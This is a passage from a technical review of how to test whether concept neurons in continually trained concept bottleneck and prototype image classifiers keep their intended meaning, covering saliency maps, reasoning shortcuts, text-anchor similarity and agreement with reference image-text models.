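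LwF did little better than fine-tuning here, although Filus and colleagues found that it preserved features well. The results are compatible because Filus and colleagues used a linear map to undo movement in the features before comparing them, whereas ICICLE's prototypes have to match the moved features directly.

ICICLE's high overlap is partly a result of its training, which penalizes changes in an old prototype's similarity at the patch where it matches best. Freezing the whole network would preserve every region exactly, but the model would learn new tasks less well. In the four-task bird experiment, a frozen model identified 21.3% of birds from the last task, compared with 48.6% for ICICLE.

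Overlap also doesn't measure whether the original region was sensible. When Rymarczyk and colleagues started new prototypes far from the existing ones, many landed on the background. A prototype that matched water after every task would have a perfect overlap of 1.

### Is it the right region?

When a concept has a name, researchers can run a stricter test by checking whether the pixels that affect its score show what the name describes. Margeloiu and colleagues did this with saliency maps. One of their methods, integrated gradients, gradually changes an image of noise into the photograph and measures how much each pixel contributes to the change in the score. The maps covered the entire bird for "wing pattern", and none of the saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg color".

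This was true of both joint and independent CBMs. Independent training fits the concept neurons without using the class error, so pressure to leak class information can't be the whole explanation. Per-class concept labels are a likely cause. If every bird of a species has the same recorded leg color, a network can predict that color from the wings, the bill or the overall shape, and finding the leg adds little accuracy.

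*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found that the highlighted regions generally differ from those a person would choose. Concepts with similar scores often had similar maps, as with brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill in one model. Occasionally a map fit its concept, such as a dagger-shaped bill, but the same pixels also contributed to other concepts, so the map looked less convincing when compared with the others.

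A region test therefore needs other concepts as controls. Suppose the feet fill 2% of a photograph and account for 20% of the saliency for "webbed feet". If they also account for 20% of the saliency for "yellow bill" and "red crown", the result is not specific to "webbed feet". The useful measure is the difference between the feet's share of the saliency for "webbed feet" and their share for the other concepts, measured on the same photographs after each task.

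*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) warns that unless CBMs are tested on other kinds of dataset, such as those with per-image concept labels, people may wrongly assume that they can't learn to use the right regions. This also matters for continual learning, where most experiments use per-class labels.

Agrawal and colleagues present more encouraging pictures for MuCIL. They plot how strongly a concept's vector attends to each image patch. These maps focus sharply on the named part, while maps from an ordinary CBM are diffuse. However, the two sets of maps come from different methods. The MuCIL maps show where one chosen attention head, out of several, drew information from, which may not be what determined the concept score. There are also too few examples to show how often the focus is right or whether it persists after later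 tasks.

Many concepts, such as "mammal" and "Australia" in the CIFAR-100 list for "kangaroo", have no image region to check. For other concepts, the background is the correct evidence, such as "a pond" in the ImageNet-100 list for the American bullfrog.

### Right classes from wrong concepts

A model can also give a concept the wrong meaning because that meaning still produces the right answers. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, call this a reasoning shortcut. They studied models in which a neural network detects concepts and a fixed logical rule turns the concepts into an answer. If training uses only the answers, any set of concepts that satisfies the rule on every training example fits the training data as well as the intended set.

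One of their benchmarks asks for the sum of two handwritten digits. The first task has only four sums: 0+6, 4+6, 2+8 and 4+8. Suppose the model always reads an image of a 6 as the number $x$. To get all four sums right, it must then read 0 as $6-x$, 4 as $10-x$, 8 as $x+2$ and 2 as $8-x$. Every whole number $x$ from 1 to 6 gives readings between 0 and 9, so there are six consistent solutions, only one of which is correct. With $x=5$, the readings are:

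| digit in the image | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| number the model reads | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The second task contains only odd digits, in all combinations. The model can learn to read odd digits correctly while still misreading even ones, and get perfect accuracy on both tasks. The mistake appears when the model is given a 4 and a 5, because it reads both as 5 and answers 10 instead of 9.

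In another benchmark, CLE4EVR, a model must classify pairs of objects by whether they share a color, a shape, both or neither. Each of the five tasks has its own two colors and two shapes. If one task has gray and red objects and the next has green and blue ones, a model can treat green as gray and blue as red without making an error in either task. But when a gray object appears beside a green one, it will wrongly classify them as sharing a color.

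Marconato and colleagues tested for this by combining digits, or objects, in ways not seen in the training tasks. Without concept labels, accuracy was about 10% on the digits and 25% on the objects. Guessing among the four possible answers about the objects would also give 25% if the answers were equally common. But on CLE4EVR the wrong concepts did not directly reduce accuracy on the tasks the model had already learned.

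When the model replayed only its old answers, adding concept labels to each task still left concept accuracy at only about 20% to 50%, because training on the next task corrupted the concepts learned in the last one. The researchers' method, COOL, also stores the old concept predictions and penalizes departures from them. On the digits, it raised concept accuracy by about 30 points and accuracy on new combinations by about 40. On the objects, it raised both by about 60 points. Labeling 1% of the training examples, or about 30 per digit task and 12 per object task, was enough for most of this gain.

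Some sequences of tasks don't allow a shortcut. In a third benchmark, the first task includes 0+0=0, which the model can get right only by reading 0 correctly, and 0+1=1 then determines how it must read 1. On this sequence, a model given the addition rule but no concept labels reached 62.0% concept accuracy when it replayed old images with their correct answers, and 81.3% when it replayed them with the earlier model's saved outputs. Someone who tested only on this sequence might conclude that concept labels were unnecessary.

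An ordinary CBM has even more freedom than these models because it learns its class layer. Training can swap the meanings of two neurons and swap their weights to match. Replaying only class labels does not prevent this on old images.

### Similarity to a text anchor

MuCIL's grounding loss trains each concept vector to match its text anchor after a shared linear map. Agrawal and colleagues report the cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and the anchors, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They varied the weights of this loss and of the concept loss, which trains the concept neurons on their labels. The table shows four of these settings for CUB.

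| concept loss weight | grounding loss weight | similarity to anchors | LA | class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 0 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0 | about 0 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Without the grounding loss, LA was 0.75 to 0.78 whenever the concept loss had a weight of at least 1, even though similarity was practically zero. LA ranged from 0.75 to 0.80 across all grounding weights. Therefore, neither measure can replace the other.

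The near-zero similarity doesn't establish that the concept vectors have lost the meaning of their text, although Agrawal and colleagues interpret it that way. When the grounding loss has no weight, nothing trains the linear map to recover the anchors. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, whereas the reported averages are around $10^{-31}$, so the map's output had probably shrunk almost to zero. Fitting a new map after training would be a fairer test of whether the vectors still encoded the text.

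High similarity is weak evidence too, because the anchor for "webbed feet" is the same whether the photograph shows a gull or a woodpecker. MuCIL receives the anchor as an input, so it could copy the anchor to the output and score 1.00 without using the photograph.

The vectors contain information from the picture, since the model classifies from them, but the grounding loss doesn't control what that information is. The 312 anchors for CUB span at most 312 of the 768 dimensions, so a linear map can recover them all while ignoring at least 456 dimensions, which can encode feet, water or the species. Similarity to the anchor can confirm which concept a vector is supposed to represent, but checking what image evidence it reflects requires images in which the concept appears without the features that usually accompany it, or the reverse.

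### Agreement with a reference model

Javadi and colleagues run the concept-based model and an image-text model on the same test images. For each neuron, they compare its scores across all the images with the image-text model's scores for every concept on the list. If the "webbed feet" neuron's scores most closely follow the image-text model's scores for "water", its best match is "water". Top-5 accuracy is the share of neurons whose intended concept is among the five closest matches.

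They used this measure to test distillation, the penalty that keeps the outputs of CI-CBM's old concept neurons close to their earlier values. The results below are for ImageNet-Subset, with an image network trained only on the first phase.

| phases | class accuracy without distillation | class accuracy with it | top-5 accuracy without distillation | top-5 accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
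| 5 | 66.5% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 64.9% | 66.2% | 41.6% | 74.9% |
| 20 | 66.1% | 66.9% | 23.6% | 57.7% |

With 20 phases, distillation changed class accuracy by 0.8 points and top-5 accuracy by 34.1 points. Without distillation, increasing the number of phases from 5 to 20 barely changed class accuracy, but more than half of the correctly matched neurons lost their match. This is some of the clearest evidence that a continually trained CBM can maintain its class accuracy while its concepts stop matching their names.

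A companion measure takes each neuron's best-matching concept and computes how similar its text is to the intended one. This score can stay high even when most neurons match the wrong concept. In the worst case it fell only to 0.786, although at most 23.6% of the neurons had the right concept as their best match. The wrong matches must therefore have averaged a similarity of at least 0.72.

For concepts named in later phases, Ji and colleagues measure agreement with the image-text model on old images, which they call old-image recall. RetroCBM's recall on CUB was about twice CI-CBM's (48.5% against 23.0%), but its class accuracy was also 5.2 points higher, so this comparison doesn't separate old-image recall from class accuracy.

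A better test is to vary how strongly RetroCBM penalizes large weights in its concept predictors. On CUB and a collection of aircraft photographs, recall changed more than class accuracy did. Recall peaked at about half the default penalty, a setting that someone tuning for class accuracy could easily miss. On CIFAR-100, recall barely changed.

Factors other than forgetting also limit recall. Training with every old image available gave the same 48.5% on CUB as RetroCBM. The remaining disagreement must come from the features or the type of predictor, so a better memory of old images wouldn't remove it.

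### When the reference is wrong

An image-text model can make the same mistake as the neuron. If the model gives high "webbed feet" scores to any bird on water, a neuron that detects water will match those scores, and one that detects feet will appear to have drifted.

Suppose the reference and a neuron each give a yes-or-no answer for every image. The reference is correct on 80% of images, and the neuron matches it on 90%. The neuron could be correct on anywhere from 70% to 90% of images, depending on how often it is correct when the two differ. A perfect neuron would match this reference on only 80% of images, so later training that fixed the neuron's mistakes could lower the match rate.

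Class accuracy is a poor measure of the reference's quality. When Javadi and colleagues added random noise as strong as the signal to the image-text scores that CI-CBM trains on, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 68.8% to 67.9%. Random noise partly cancels out over many images, unlike a consistent confusion between feet and water, so the experiment probably understates the harm a bad reference could do to the concepts.

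Using one image-text model for training and another for testing helps expose errors peculiar to one of them. Javadi and colleagues describe using SigLIP for the training scores and CLIP for the reference. On CIFAR-100 with five phases, top-5 accuracy was 87.7% after training with SigLIP and 73.6% after training with CLIP, a much larger difference than the 3 points added by distillation. But two models that learned from similar captioned pictures may share errors, such as associating webbed feet with water. Javadi and colleagues acknowledge that CI-CBM sometimes links concepts to the wrong classes, and they don't know whether its training or the image-text model is responsible.

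Human labels on a small set of images can show how far to trust the reference. The set should include awkward cases, such as geese on grass and dippers in streams, since a random sample may contain few of them. On CUB, only human labels revealed how poorly RetroCBM's new color concepts distinguish birds of the same species.

Margeloiu and colleagues suggested going further by showing domain experts what the neurons have learned. For a model trained in stages, a researcher could collect the photographs that the "webbed feet" neuron scores highest after the first task and after the last, drawing both sets from the same pool of old and new birds. The researcher could then ask people who don't know the neuron's name what each set has in common. If they answer "webbed feet" for the first set and "water" for the second, the neuron's meaning has changed.
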